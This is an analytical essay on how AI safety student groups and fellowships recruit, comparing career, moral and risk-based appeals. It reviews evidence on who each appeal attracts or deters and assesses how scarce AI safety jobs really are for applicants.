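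In the model, anything people give up also counts as a sign that they want to help. That may be fair for someone who walks between remote farms to check on children. It is less convincing for a mathematician who turns down a bank to study neural networks, who may just find them more interesting. Intellectual satisfaction partly motivates Neel Nanda, who turned away from finance. Talented recruits who accept lower pay could be committed to AI safety, or to a kind of research that happens to be useful at the moment.

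Finally, everyone in Zambia could see that health workers helped people. Ashraf and colleagues expect similar results only where the benefit of the work is common knowledge, and the benefit of AI safety work isn't. A talented, caring student who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction has no prosocial reason to turn down a better offer elsewhere. A career poster may therefore also need to explain the danger to attract the additional talented, caring applicants that the model predicts.

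So career framing looks safest for a selective programme that leads to modestly paid work, and riskiest for an open reading group whose poster features the highest-paying AI companies.

### A trial that student groups could run

AI safety organisations experiment with their advertising, but they have learned little about framing. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* reports that the organisation hadn't tested any changes to the wording of its advertisements. BlueDot rewrote them for the next course to focus on the course's benefits and credibility "rather than something generic about AI", and thought this was a big improvement, but again didn't test it thoroughly. Jones's (2024) *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* found that paid advertisements for the March course had brought in too few people to analyse.

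A student group could run a better experiment with a mass email, randomly assigning each address on a university list to one of three versions. The career version might have the subject line "Start a career in AI safety", the moral version "Help make AI go well for everyone" and the risk version "AI could escape human control". The body of each email would develop the same idea in two or three sentences. The group's name, the programme, the deadline, the sender and the application form would stay the same. A separate link in each email would record which version brought each applicant in.

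All three emails would have to be true, so a group that can't help students find jobs shouldn't promise them careers for the sake of an experiment.

Reviewers shouldn't know which email each applicant received. They could assess talent with a short technical or analytical exercise. Commitment is harder to measure because applicants know what the group wants to hear. The group could give every applicant $20 and let them privately keep it or give some to charity. However, this would measure general generosity more than concern about AI, and richer students can give more easily. The group could also offer participants a choice, later in the term, between a CV workshop and a dull but useful job, such as checking data for a safety researcher.

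After applying, all students would receive the same information about careers, ethics and the danger, as the Zambian recruits did. Otherwise the career email might change how students behaved on the course as well as who joined it.

Friends will compare emails, which would make the effects of the versions harder to tell apart. The group could reduce this problem by sending everyone in a hall of residence the same version, but people in the same hall resemble one another, so the trial would need more students. The researchers in Zambia accepted a similar drawback when they assigned whole districts to one version.

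The main obstacle is sample size. The Behavioral Insights Team recommends sending at least 2,500 postcards for each message. If 2% of students normally apply, a trial with 2,500 students per version would have a good chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if one raised the application rate to about 3.3%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 students per version, or more than 11,000 for all three.

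Testing whether the career email attracts less committed applicants would be harder still. A trial would need roughly 250 applicants per version to have a good chance of detecting a gap in prosociality as large as the one between the average applicants each appeal drew in Zambia. That is more than Harvard and MIT together attracted in autumn 2022. Comparing only the best applicants, which matters most to a selective programme, would require several times as many.

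No single group could manage this in a term, but Kairos could ask many of the organisers it supports to send the same three emails. It should publish how many students received each version and how many applied. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* criticises organisations in the field for often publishing a percentage without saying how many people it came from.

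## What recruits are told, and who is put off

All three emails in such a trial could be true and still leave students badly informed. A student might answer the email about starting a career, attend for a month, and only then learn that the organisers think AI could kill everyone. That student might reasonably feel tricked.

A group can leave out its main concern, or reveal it only after people have joined and made friends. It can also state the concern so starkly that it drives away people who might have listened. Organisers who worry most about scaring students off are probably the most tempted to say too little or say it late.

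### What the organisers voted for

*AI safety university groups*, an earlier guide for organisers, suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity "to appear more mainstream". By 2024 most organisers seem to have rejected this advice.

The evidence comes from that year's organisers' guide, which asked 11 groups to write separate accounts of what they had tried, so that they wouldn't just copy one another's opinions, and received seven. The 21 claims that organisers voted on that August came mainly from these accounts. The organisers voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim that outreach should be "as truthful as possible", including sounding "doomy".

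It seems odd for people who want to be open about catastrophe to vote against being as truthful as possible. This is probably partly because the wording tied truthfulness to gloom. An organiser who thinks catastrophe is unlikely couldn't sound doomy without misrepresenting their view. Others may have thought a poster should name the danger and leave the probabilities for a conversation. Some may have expected the worst and preferred not to say so, but the vote doesn't show how many had each reason. Eight organisers wanted to discuss the claim, but the guide has no summary of what they said.

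The organisers also left groups largely free to choose how to name the danger, from "existential risks" to "risks from advanced AI". A group whose leaders think AI will probably kill everyone could use the milder phrase on its poster and still comply with the 9–0.5 vote, even if many readers would think of deepfakes.

The sample was small and unusual, with about 15 people at a workshop for organisers, and around a third of them didn't vote either way on naming the risk. It included nobody who had been put off by a poster. The guide describes its contents as "rough early guesses".

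The same organisers prefer motivated applicants to talented ones, which gives them a practical reason to be candid. Applicants who think they are signing up for a machine-learning course can only show that they are keen on machine learning.

### A broad invitation in British Columbia

Lucy and Josh, who founded the group at the University of British Columbia, tried to include everyone. The group's leaders worried about different things, including extinction, autonomous weapons and deepfakes, so they defined AI safety broadly enough to cover them all but emphasized catastrophic risks. They had hoped to get one to three students really excited. More than 50 people came to the launch event, and 58 applied for the first technical introduction. The group accepted 32 of them.

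Most members cared mainly about harms that AI was already causing. They consistently outnumbered those worried about extinction, and the founders describe a "tug-of-war" in which members kept asking to talk more about the present. The group later focused its programmes on extreme risks, but the founders weren't sure how well this was received. They now advise new groups that care about catastrophe to start small, make that concern part of the group's culture, and only then expand.

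Josh thought AI had a double-digit chance of causing extinction within a decade, and he was confused that participants weren't acting as if they agreed. Their average intention to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI had barely risen, from 3.41 to 3.69, and even that rise could be due to some people not answering the second time. If the 16 who did answer were all among the original 22, and the other six had started with an average of about 2.7, the average would have risen that much without any of the 16 changing their minds.

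Josh cited out-of-reach jobs and weak belief in the danger. He also thought that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments, and that few ever reorganise their lives around an idea. He didn't blame the broad definition, but it could have contributed, because an invitation that mentions deepfakes will attract some people with no particular interest in extinction.

But a narrower invitation might have attracted 15 applicants who were more committed on average and still produced fewer safety researchers. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group helped cause at least some of these career decisions. They had originally hoped for four or more within two years.

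### Telling people gradually

Organisers at the University of Buenos Aires also presented their course broadly, as an exploration of AI's risks and its effects on society. They didn't emphasise catastrophe, and left the heavier subjects to the readings. A physics professor came because she wanted to learn how to reduce bias in her research. She became a regular and found that AI safety was much bigger than she had expected.

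In Vancouver the members tried to pull the group towards their own concerns, while in Buenos Aires the course seems to have drawn people towards the organisers' concerns. Set readings alone can't explain the difference, because Vancouver's introductory course had them too. The Buenos Aires account is also only a few sentences, with no figures, from someone who had recently helped start the group. Anyone who resented the gradual approach would probably have stopped coming.

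An organiser at the Rochester Institute of Technology liked a similar approach, starting with the mistakes machine-learning systems already make and treating the destruction of humanity as the extreme case of the same problem. The organiser admitted that someone would still have to explain the extreme case. If nobody does, the gentle introduction leaves recruits uninformed about it.

An effective altruism organiser at Georgia Tech had the opposite worry, that students might like a talk about doing good, look the movement up afterwards, find that much of it was about existential risk, and feel duped. So the organiser listed existential risks from climate change, pandemics and advanced AI alongside global poverty and animal welfare when introducing the group. Students still seemed interested and happy to join the mailing list, so briefly mentioning existential risk at the start may put off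 very few of them.

### What put researchers off in 2022

Technical audiences were harder to please. As a student in Tübingen, Marius Hobbhahn had 100 to 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with doctoral students. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reports that people took him less seriously when he began with existential risk. Some seemed to suspect him of seeking attention, or of describing an enormous harm so that they would overlook how unlikely it was. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to understand what happens inside a neural network or to control a powerful one.

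Hobbhahn found it easier not to mention existential risk unless someone asked. He also stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers were worried, because a hard sell could feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. But people who agreed with him rarely changed what they did. Many instead redescribed their existing research to sound like safety work, which he admitted doing himself. A technical opening got people to listen to him, but it may also have made this relabelling easier.

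Vael Gates and Collin Burns got similar results when they tested introductory readings in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* But all the readers read the texts in the same order and could see who had written them, so a low rating might partly reflect when a text was read or its author's reputation. The difference between the two most popular texts, which scored 5.7 and 5.4 out of 7, could easily be due to chance. Gates and Burns asked whether readers liked, agreed with and learned from each text, but not whether it had changed their minds. One commenter thought the study wrongly assumed that the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed work.

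Longer conversations may do more, since a sceptic can raise objections in an interview but not with a poster. Gates also interviewed AI researchers about the risks, and *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said five or six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

All these researchers gave their opinions when Hobbhahn was asking people to look at GPT-3 and imagine what a similar system might do in ten years. Their reactions are a poor guide to what a computer science student would think now.

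### Newer tests of stark messages

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and randomly gave each one of four passages. One was a vivid, emotional scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The others were a sober warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies, and a magazine article that mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence.

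Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage clearly changed their opinions more than the others. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. It doesn't support the idea that an emotional warning turns experts against AI safety, but it can't rule it out.

The same survey found that 77% of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This seems at first to conflict with the results of a much larger survey. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs.

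Both results could be true of the same people, since a researcher can think catastrophes deserve attention and still worry more about fraud. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* cautions that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group, though still only 4%, worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Another 5% were most worried about hype, so a poster about extinction in a computer science department might reach more people who are sick of exaggeration than people who are already most worried about extinction.

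Newcomers may react quite differently. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky whose title is about as stark as a message can be. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience before and after how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, one had never heard the arguments before. The rest answered as follows:

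| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The 20% of experts who became less worried were two people. The result for newcomers is more striking, but everyone had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

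Another 40 people filled in the first questionnaire but not the second. Some probably left for unrelated reasons, but others may have left because they disliked what they heard, and an organiser would want to know about them. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask whether anyone planned to act on the risk.

Organisers can put people off with unfamiliar terms as well as frightening ones. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS 2024, a leading AI research conference, what AGI stands for. Only 63% knew. The blogger also polled Americans and found that 57% worried about losing control of AI, about as many as worried about jobs and wages. A poster that says "People could lose control of AI" may therefore be both clearer and more candid than one about "AGI safety".

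### Whom each appeal loses

Career appeals can put off people who suspect a hidden purpose. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) described campus groups as part of a funded "pipeline" of young people who would enter top AI companies and push for change from the inside. The groups taught students machine learning and helped them find jobs. A student who has read this may suspect that an offer of skills and internships is meant to draw them into that pipeline.

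*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes the point more neutrally, treating career advice as one way the AI safety community develops and passes on its ideas. This seems right, since an adviser who ranks careers by how much they reduce existential risk is also teaching students that existential risk matters. Students should be able to tell that this is happening, even if there is nothing sinister about it.

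Moral appeals are more likely to lose people who don't want to join a close community. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a field in which researchers, funders and company employees are often friends, colleagues or partners. Someone vetting applicants for a new research team told the magazine that it was much easier to take a person he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Students who hear an appeal to shared values may reasonably wonder whether they would be seen as outsiders. Advertising jobs instead of values wouldn't solve this if the same few groups of friends still did the hiring.

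Some insiders share the complaint. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, whose main criticisms of the field included "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular".

Appeals based on extinction risk can put off people who care more about current problems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may lead people who reject predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on current problems, such as systems that fail when their data are noisy, partly because they searched for words like "robust". They didn't measure how many researchers the focus on extinction had driven away. But a student who wants to make medical software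 reliable could easily conclude from a poster about human extinction that the group isn't for them.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses some of the other people missing from the field. It cites a 2025 survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women work in AI safety, especially in technical roles. Several of the campaigners it quotes want to start with jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, then move on to extinction. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement which takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. British Columbia's tug-of-war was a small example of this. But the article also points out that existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so campaigners may need to raise it alongside other issues.

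Political outlook also matters, though its effect changes over time. Someone who had talked about AI safety with 30 to 50 academics told Hobbhahn in 2022 that those on the left responded best to concerns about algorithmic bias and unemployment, while conservatives were surprisingly receptive to extinction risk. By 2026, YouGov found more concern about extinction among liberals than among conservatives.

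Stark language can also attract people no group would want. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly written online about existential risk and posted in the chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of dire warnings about the climate haven't led to much violence against oil executives. This is a reasonable defence of talking about the danger, but organisers should be careful about how they describe the people building AI.

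### Emphasis and concealment

A student group at Northwestern University opened its invitation to the *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) by asking how to make AI "robustly serve human values". It then promised the skills to apply for "a bevy of research/engineering internships". Those opening lines don't mention catastrophe. AISST, at Harvard, announces its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* as an introduction to "risks from advanced AI", and the discussion questions include misuse, misalignment and whether to pause AI development. Neither page is alarming, but the Harvard one gives a much better idea of what the organisers think about.

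Leading with careers seems to mislead students when what it leaves out would have changed their decision and they had no easy way to find it out first. Northwestern's invitation doesn't seem to have done this. It linked to the syllabus, so students could check beforehand, and it asked for about two hours a week for six weeks, so they could leave without losing much time. A group that asks for a summer, or for a place in someone's social life, ought to say more at the start, because learning what the group is for isn't much use once a student has made most of their friends there.

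A bank's recruitment posters can be selective without being deceptive because students already know roughly what a bank does. The term "AI safety" is less clear. Hobbhahn kept meeting academics who thought, understandably, that it meant fairness or self-driving cars. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), some researchers endorse a broad conception of the field, but in practice people often restrict it to catastrophic risks from future systems. Students therefore can't tell from the words "AI safety" on a poster which kind of group they are joining.

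Claire Zabel's worry about introducing people to one cause while hoping they will work on another also applies here. A group can be completely open about extinction and still not mention that it hopes students will change their careers. British Columbia's participants at least had a strong hint of this hope, because the organisers asked them about changing careers after the first session.

A group can put careers first if it also gives its reason, as the University of Southern California's group did in the curriculum that Joshua Clymer praised in *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs*. It could check its invitation against its latest grant application. The two can emphasise different things, but a student who read the application shouldn't be shocked.

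Organisers can be candid without putting their most frightening estimate on a poster. They can say that serious researchers disagree about the danger, and give their own view to anyone who asks. An invitation might read: "Learn to do research on AI systems. We run this course because we think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and we hope some of you will help prevent it."

The second sentence would put off some students, including a few who might have been persuaded if they had heard the technical arguments first. If British Columbia's group had used a sentence like that, it would probably have received fewer than 58 applications, but its founders might have spent less of the year arguing about the group's purpose.

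## Whether the promised careers exist

A recruitment poster that openly describes the risk of catastrophe can still mislead students about jobs. AI safety is a growing field with careers in it, but students want to know their chances of getting one, which are harder to estimate.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has the latest detailed count of people working full-time on AI safety, made by listing organisations, looking at their websites, and estimating the number at each. The total was about 1,100 in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022, growing roughly 40% a year. About 600 did technical work. The other 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work, up from 100 in 2022.

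The count is rough, and the real total could easily be double. Readers objected that it missed academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and perhaps dozens of organisations. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the centre's count was too high, since only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

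How many careers exist depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports LinkedIn's finding that AI safety vacancies rose by 91% in a year, but LinkedIn's category is very broad. One of the article's examples is an analyst job at Anthropic that pays up to $285,000 and involves compliance with safety rules, including child protection. A student group that advertises careers in AI safety probably doesn't have this kind of job in mind.

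### More jobs, worse odds

A field can add jobs every year while each newcomer's chances get worse. Ryan Kidd of MATS writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications from would-be fellows grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of researchers actually working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and applicants and jobs then grow at those rates:

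| | Applicants | Jobs | Chance of getting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| After one year | 1,800 | 125 | 6.9% |
| After two years | 3,240 | 156 | 4.8% |
| After three years | 5,832 | 195 | 3.3% |

An organiser could truthfully tell the last group of applicants that the number of jobs had almost doubled in three years.

Application counts probably overstate the competition. One person may apply to several programmes, and Kairos thought many of SPAR's extra applications were weak, so a strong student's chances may have fallen less than the overall acceptance rate. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) relays a report that BlueDot's applications were growing 4.7-fold a year, but applying for a free online course is easy.

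The number of people finishing training is more worrying. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 will complete other kinds. If the field had 1,100 jobs and grew by another 40%, it would add 440. Even if the true number of jobs were twice as high, the same growth would add only 880 for those 2,300 people.

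The situation isn't quite that bad, because some fellows will return to their degrees, take a second fellowship or replace someone who leaves. But Josh at British Columbia suspected that his members thought these careers were out of reach, and they may have been partly right.

### Getting into a programme

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers (5.7%). MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against a rubric. Mentors considered 804 applicants and ranked 189 of them. On the largest track, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%, so a student whose main strength was enthusiasm would have struggled.

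Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. SPAR was once the obvious fallback for people these programmes rejected. But if it accepted 500 of the 6,000 applicants to its latest round, it would still reject more than 90% of them.

The pay is decent for those who get in. In autumn 2026, MATS paid a stipend of about $1,250 a week and covered housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays $3,850 a week, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, and over 40% of its first cohort joined the company full-time.

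MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. That is impressive, but MATS accepts only one applicant in 17, so its alumni will include many people who would have found jobs anyway. Pivotal names some impressive employers of its 129 alumni but does not give the proportion who found safety jobs, which would be more useful than the names to a student choosing between fellowships.

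BlueDot's figures are closer to what an ordinary newcomer might expect. Of the more than 7,000 people it has reached, nearly 1,000, or about one in seven, now have full-time AI safety roles. Some would have found such roles without BlueDot, and 80,000 Hours illustrates its effect by supposing that the course made each of them only 10% more likely to join the field. The total of nearly 1,000 is also close to the 1,100 people in the September 2025 count, so either BlueDot has taught most of the field or it uses a broader definition of an AI safety role.

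Applying takes time too. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports spending 22 hours applying to an earlier MATS round, including 13 on applications to individual mentors, and not getting an offer. In summer 2026, 678 people reached the mentors' review but received no offer. If each spent 20 hours applying, their combined time was about seven years of full-time work.

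Some of that work will be useful for any later applications. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* raises the concern that discouraged applicants will leave the field, and examines rejection letters from 20 organisations. Almost all the letters advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is probably frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter for people who fell short in different ways.

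### Is it worth trying?

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* offers a simple model of someone who gives up work for a while to look for a job in AI safety. They can apply for *L* jobs a year, and each application succeeds with probability *p*. A job is worth an extra *S* a year to them, including any change in salary and the value they place on the good they would do. They discount the future at a rate *r*, so *S* a year is worth *S/r* today. Searching costs them *c* a year, mostly in lost earnings.

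A year of searching brings *Lp* successes on average, so it is worthwhile if

*LpS/r > c*

In a made-up example, someone can apply for 24 jobs a year, and getting one would be worth an extra $50,000 a year to them. At a discount rate of 0.1, getting a job is worth $500,000 today. If searching costs $100,000 a year, they break even when each application has a 0.83% chance of success.

If their chance is slightly better, at 1%, they should try for six months, because on average they come out about $9,000 ahead. But about 89% of the time they will spend $50,000 and find nothing.

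Nearly all of an adviser's clients could therefore fail whether the advice was good or terrible, and the results would look almost the same. Telling the two apart requires knowing *p*, and few programmes publish enough data for an applicant to estimate it.

The model probably overstates individual applicants' prospects. It assumes that people who fail can return to their old jobs, which its author admits may be optimistic in the present economy. It also treats each application as an independent chance, although the next employer is quite likely to notice the same weaknesses as the last one. Sending a few applications before resigning would usually make sense.

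Students have much less to lose, because someone who applies during term gives up evenings instead of a salary. If trying costs $10,000 a year, the break-even chance falls to 0.083%. It is therefore much easier to justify suggesting an AI safety career to a second-year student than to an engineer with a mortgage. The student's largest loss may come later, if they turn down a good job elsewhere to keep trying.

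### How a moral appeal can oversell a career

Career posters aren't the only ones that can lead people into bad gambles. Suppose the AI safety job pays $50,000 a year less than the person's current one, and the other numbers in the first example stay the same. Whether they should try now depends entirely on how much they value the good they would do:

| Value placed on the good done each year | Yearly gain from the job | Break-even chance per application | How often six months of trying fails at that chance |
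|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$50,000 | Never worth trying | – |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.83% | 90% |
| $250,000 | $200,000 | 0.21% | 98% |
| $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.04% | 99.5% |

A person who cares only about salary won't apply. A person who thinks the work is worth a million dollars a year will apply despite almost certain failure, and anyone who believes they might help save 8 billion people could justify applying forever. The moral poster can have this effect without mentioning jobs, as long as it convinces people that the stakes are enormous.

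In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so huge that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* prompted a discussion of whether ordinary long shots deserve the same suspicion. One commenter thought that cancer researchers had a decent chance of contributing to a breakthrough, but that people working in AI safety would find it harder to make a difference and to know whether they had.

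Moral appeals also encourage people to count all the good done in a job as their own. If someone else would have taken the job, a person's counterfactual impact is only the extra good they do compared with that replacement. In the second row of the table, the work is worth $100,000 a year. If the next candidate would have been 90% as good, the applicant adds only $10,000 worth of good and loses $50,000 in pay, so applying isn't worthwhile however good their chances are. The pay cut makes sense only if the applicant is more than twice as good as the next candidate.

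Some students will make a huge difference by taking an AI safety job. 80,000 Hours says the best candidate for such a job is often significantly better than the second-best, and that employers sometimes can't fill a position at all. But a recruiter who tells a lecture hall of students that each of them could make a huge difference is wrong about most of them.

### When more applicants help

Recruiting that is bad for most applicants might still be good for the field if it helps employers find somebody exceptional. This depends on how much applicants differ in talent. The next table assumes that one organisation has one job and always picks the best applicant. It shows how good that person would be on average, compared with an average applicant, under two standard assumptions about how talent is distributed (exponential, and Fréchet with shape 2).

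| Applicants | Best one, if talent is moderately unequal | Best one, if talent is extremely unequal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 times the average | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 5.2 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 7.5 times | 32 times |
| 10,000 | 9.8 times | 100 times |

Suppose each extra applicant loses time worth 1% of what an average hire would contribute. If the number of applicants rises from 100 to 1,000, the extra 900 together lose time worth the contributions of nine average hires. If talent is moderately unequal, the employer gains only the equivalent of 2.3 average hires, so most of that time is wasted. If talent is extremely unequal, the gain is about 22, and recruiters should seek more applicants.

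80,000 Hours thinks top performers in the field are considerably more productive than their peers. That may be true, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. The case for recruiting thousands of extra applicants depends on how large that difference is and on whether selectors can recognise the best person.

Even in the extremely unequal case, the field benefits and the rejected applicants bear most of the losses. An organisation that reports record applications to its funders has little reason to notice those losses.

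### Too many researchers and too few of everyone else

Employers say they can't find people, even though applicants complain about a lack of jobs. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluator METR, told Business Insider that people are now a bigger constraint than money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff, and Barnes would ideally like many times more. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year.

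Both complaints can be true because employers mostly want people who don't need much help. In late 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others. This shortage made organisations extremely selective about juniors. Employers were most persuaded by having worked with a candidate directly, or by a strong recommendation from a researcher they trusted. A good fellowship is therefore very valuable, and talented students who don't know anyone have a hard time getting hired.

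Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to be a MATS mentor are growing even faster than applications to be a fellow, so a lack of willing mentors can't be the whole problem. But mentoring someone for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than hiring them.

Experience in other fields doesn't necessarily make it easier to enter AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes candidates with useful skills who eventually take other work because they need a job. It attributes this to the market's failure to match them with employers.

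Christopher Clay thinks the field trains the wrong mix of people. After completing Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't yet started university, he expected to move on fairly easily, but he spent six months applying unsuccessfully to other fellowships. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, published in August 2025, he counted over 20 full-time training fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. He argues that this leads newcomers to see research as the only way in, and that someone who narrowly fails to become a researcher might have been outstanding in government or advocacy.

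Clay had spent only about 30 hours on the subject and warned that there was little data, but leaders of AI safety organisations mostly agreed with him. As an example of the imbalance, 80,000 Hours describes how IAPS, a policy think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship while hearing from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run it.

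Becoming a generalist instead of a researcher may not be easier for students. None of Clay's three non-research fellowships accepted more than 2% of applicants, which made them even harder to enter than the research ones. Employers need generalists but offer beginners very few places to learn the work. One commenter suggested that this is because a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, while bad operations work can damage the whole organisation.

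Employers also often want generalists who understand the research. Clay compared two hypothetical candidates: a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager, and an experienced manager with a business degree who had discovered AI safety later. He thought employers were too quick to favour the first. Someone who had done a lot of hiring replied that they would also choose the former fellow, because they could teach a technical person to manage people but couldn't teach the other candidate enough about the research to set priorities. Clay said this changed his mind. Another reader had taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out.

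The shortage is therefore better news for a computer science student who likes organising things than for a history student who has heard that AI safety needs generalists.

Field-building jobs are also harder to promote through career appeals. 80,000 Hours says they usually pay less than technical work and count for less outside AI safety. A group that advertises papers and research mentors is attracting people to the most crowded part of the field, while the work that most needs doing looks worse on a CV. Moral appeals may have an advantage here, because recruiters can use them to ask people to do whatever is most useful.

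People who start organisations at least create jobs instead of competing for them. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal argues that many recent hires at larger safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining new field-building organisations. Kidd also wants more founders, but acknowledges a conflict of interest because he runs the kind of organisation he wants people to admire. Starting an organisation is a lot to ask of a 20-year-old, but student groups give people some practice. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

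### What AI does to a first job

Even an accurate account of today's jobs may not help a student who graduates in 2029. AI systems already do some of the work in AI safety research, and they are probably best at the tasks that beginners used to do.

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers benefited most because they could tell when the AI had designed something badly and send it back, whereas junior engineers often accepted code that somebody had to rewrite later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with the judgement to decide what was worth doing. AI agents have improved a great deal since those interviews, so the change could come sooner.

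This complicates Joshua Clymer's plan to attract students with machine-learning projects. Employers in late 2025 still wanted people who could quickly run experiments for someone else's research agenda, and a club like ML @ Berkeley would be a good place to learn that. But employers also expect AI to take over that kind of work. The club might help its members more by making them choose the project and defend their choice.

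Coding agents may improve students' prospects. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, discusses how these agents are lowering the engineering barrier to AI research. A student with good ideas and mediocre programming skills can now test those ideas. But they can't easily show an employer that they have good judgement when thousands of other applicants have the same tools and a polished project.

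MATS didn't systematically check how well its previous report, from 2024, had predicted demand, so students shouldn't plan a whole degree around the latest one. Economists disagree about how much AI has reduced entry-level hiring in other exposed occupations, such as programming. If it has reduced hiring a lot, a student who fails to get into AI safety may not find the well-paid software job they were counting on as a fallback, though they would also be giving up less by trying.

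### Useful within a year

People who want to recruit many more students can reply that newcomers don't need a long career to be worth training. AI safety is a young field, and some people become useful within a year.

Max Nadeau's story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* is an encouraging example. At a retreat, he met someone who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to be in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks. The work led to an internship, and by the time he graduated he had an offer from Open Philanthropy, where he now helps fund technical safety research.

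Marius Hobbhahn moved just as fast. He began doing safety research on the side in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which had about 19 staff by 2025. But his degrees had prepared him for the work, and Nadeau had learned practical skills from another researcher at university, so most newcomers will probably take longer than the people in Bergal's success stories.

More money may also create more jobs. Kairos has its $50 million, and Anthropic employees could give far more if the company's shares become easy to sell. But METR can raise the money it needs and can't find the people, which suggests that money alone won't be enough. New funding would help beginners most if it paid senior researchers to supervise them, or supported organisations willing to hire people who aren't ready yet.

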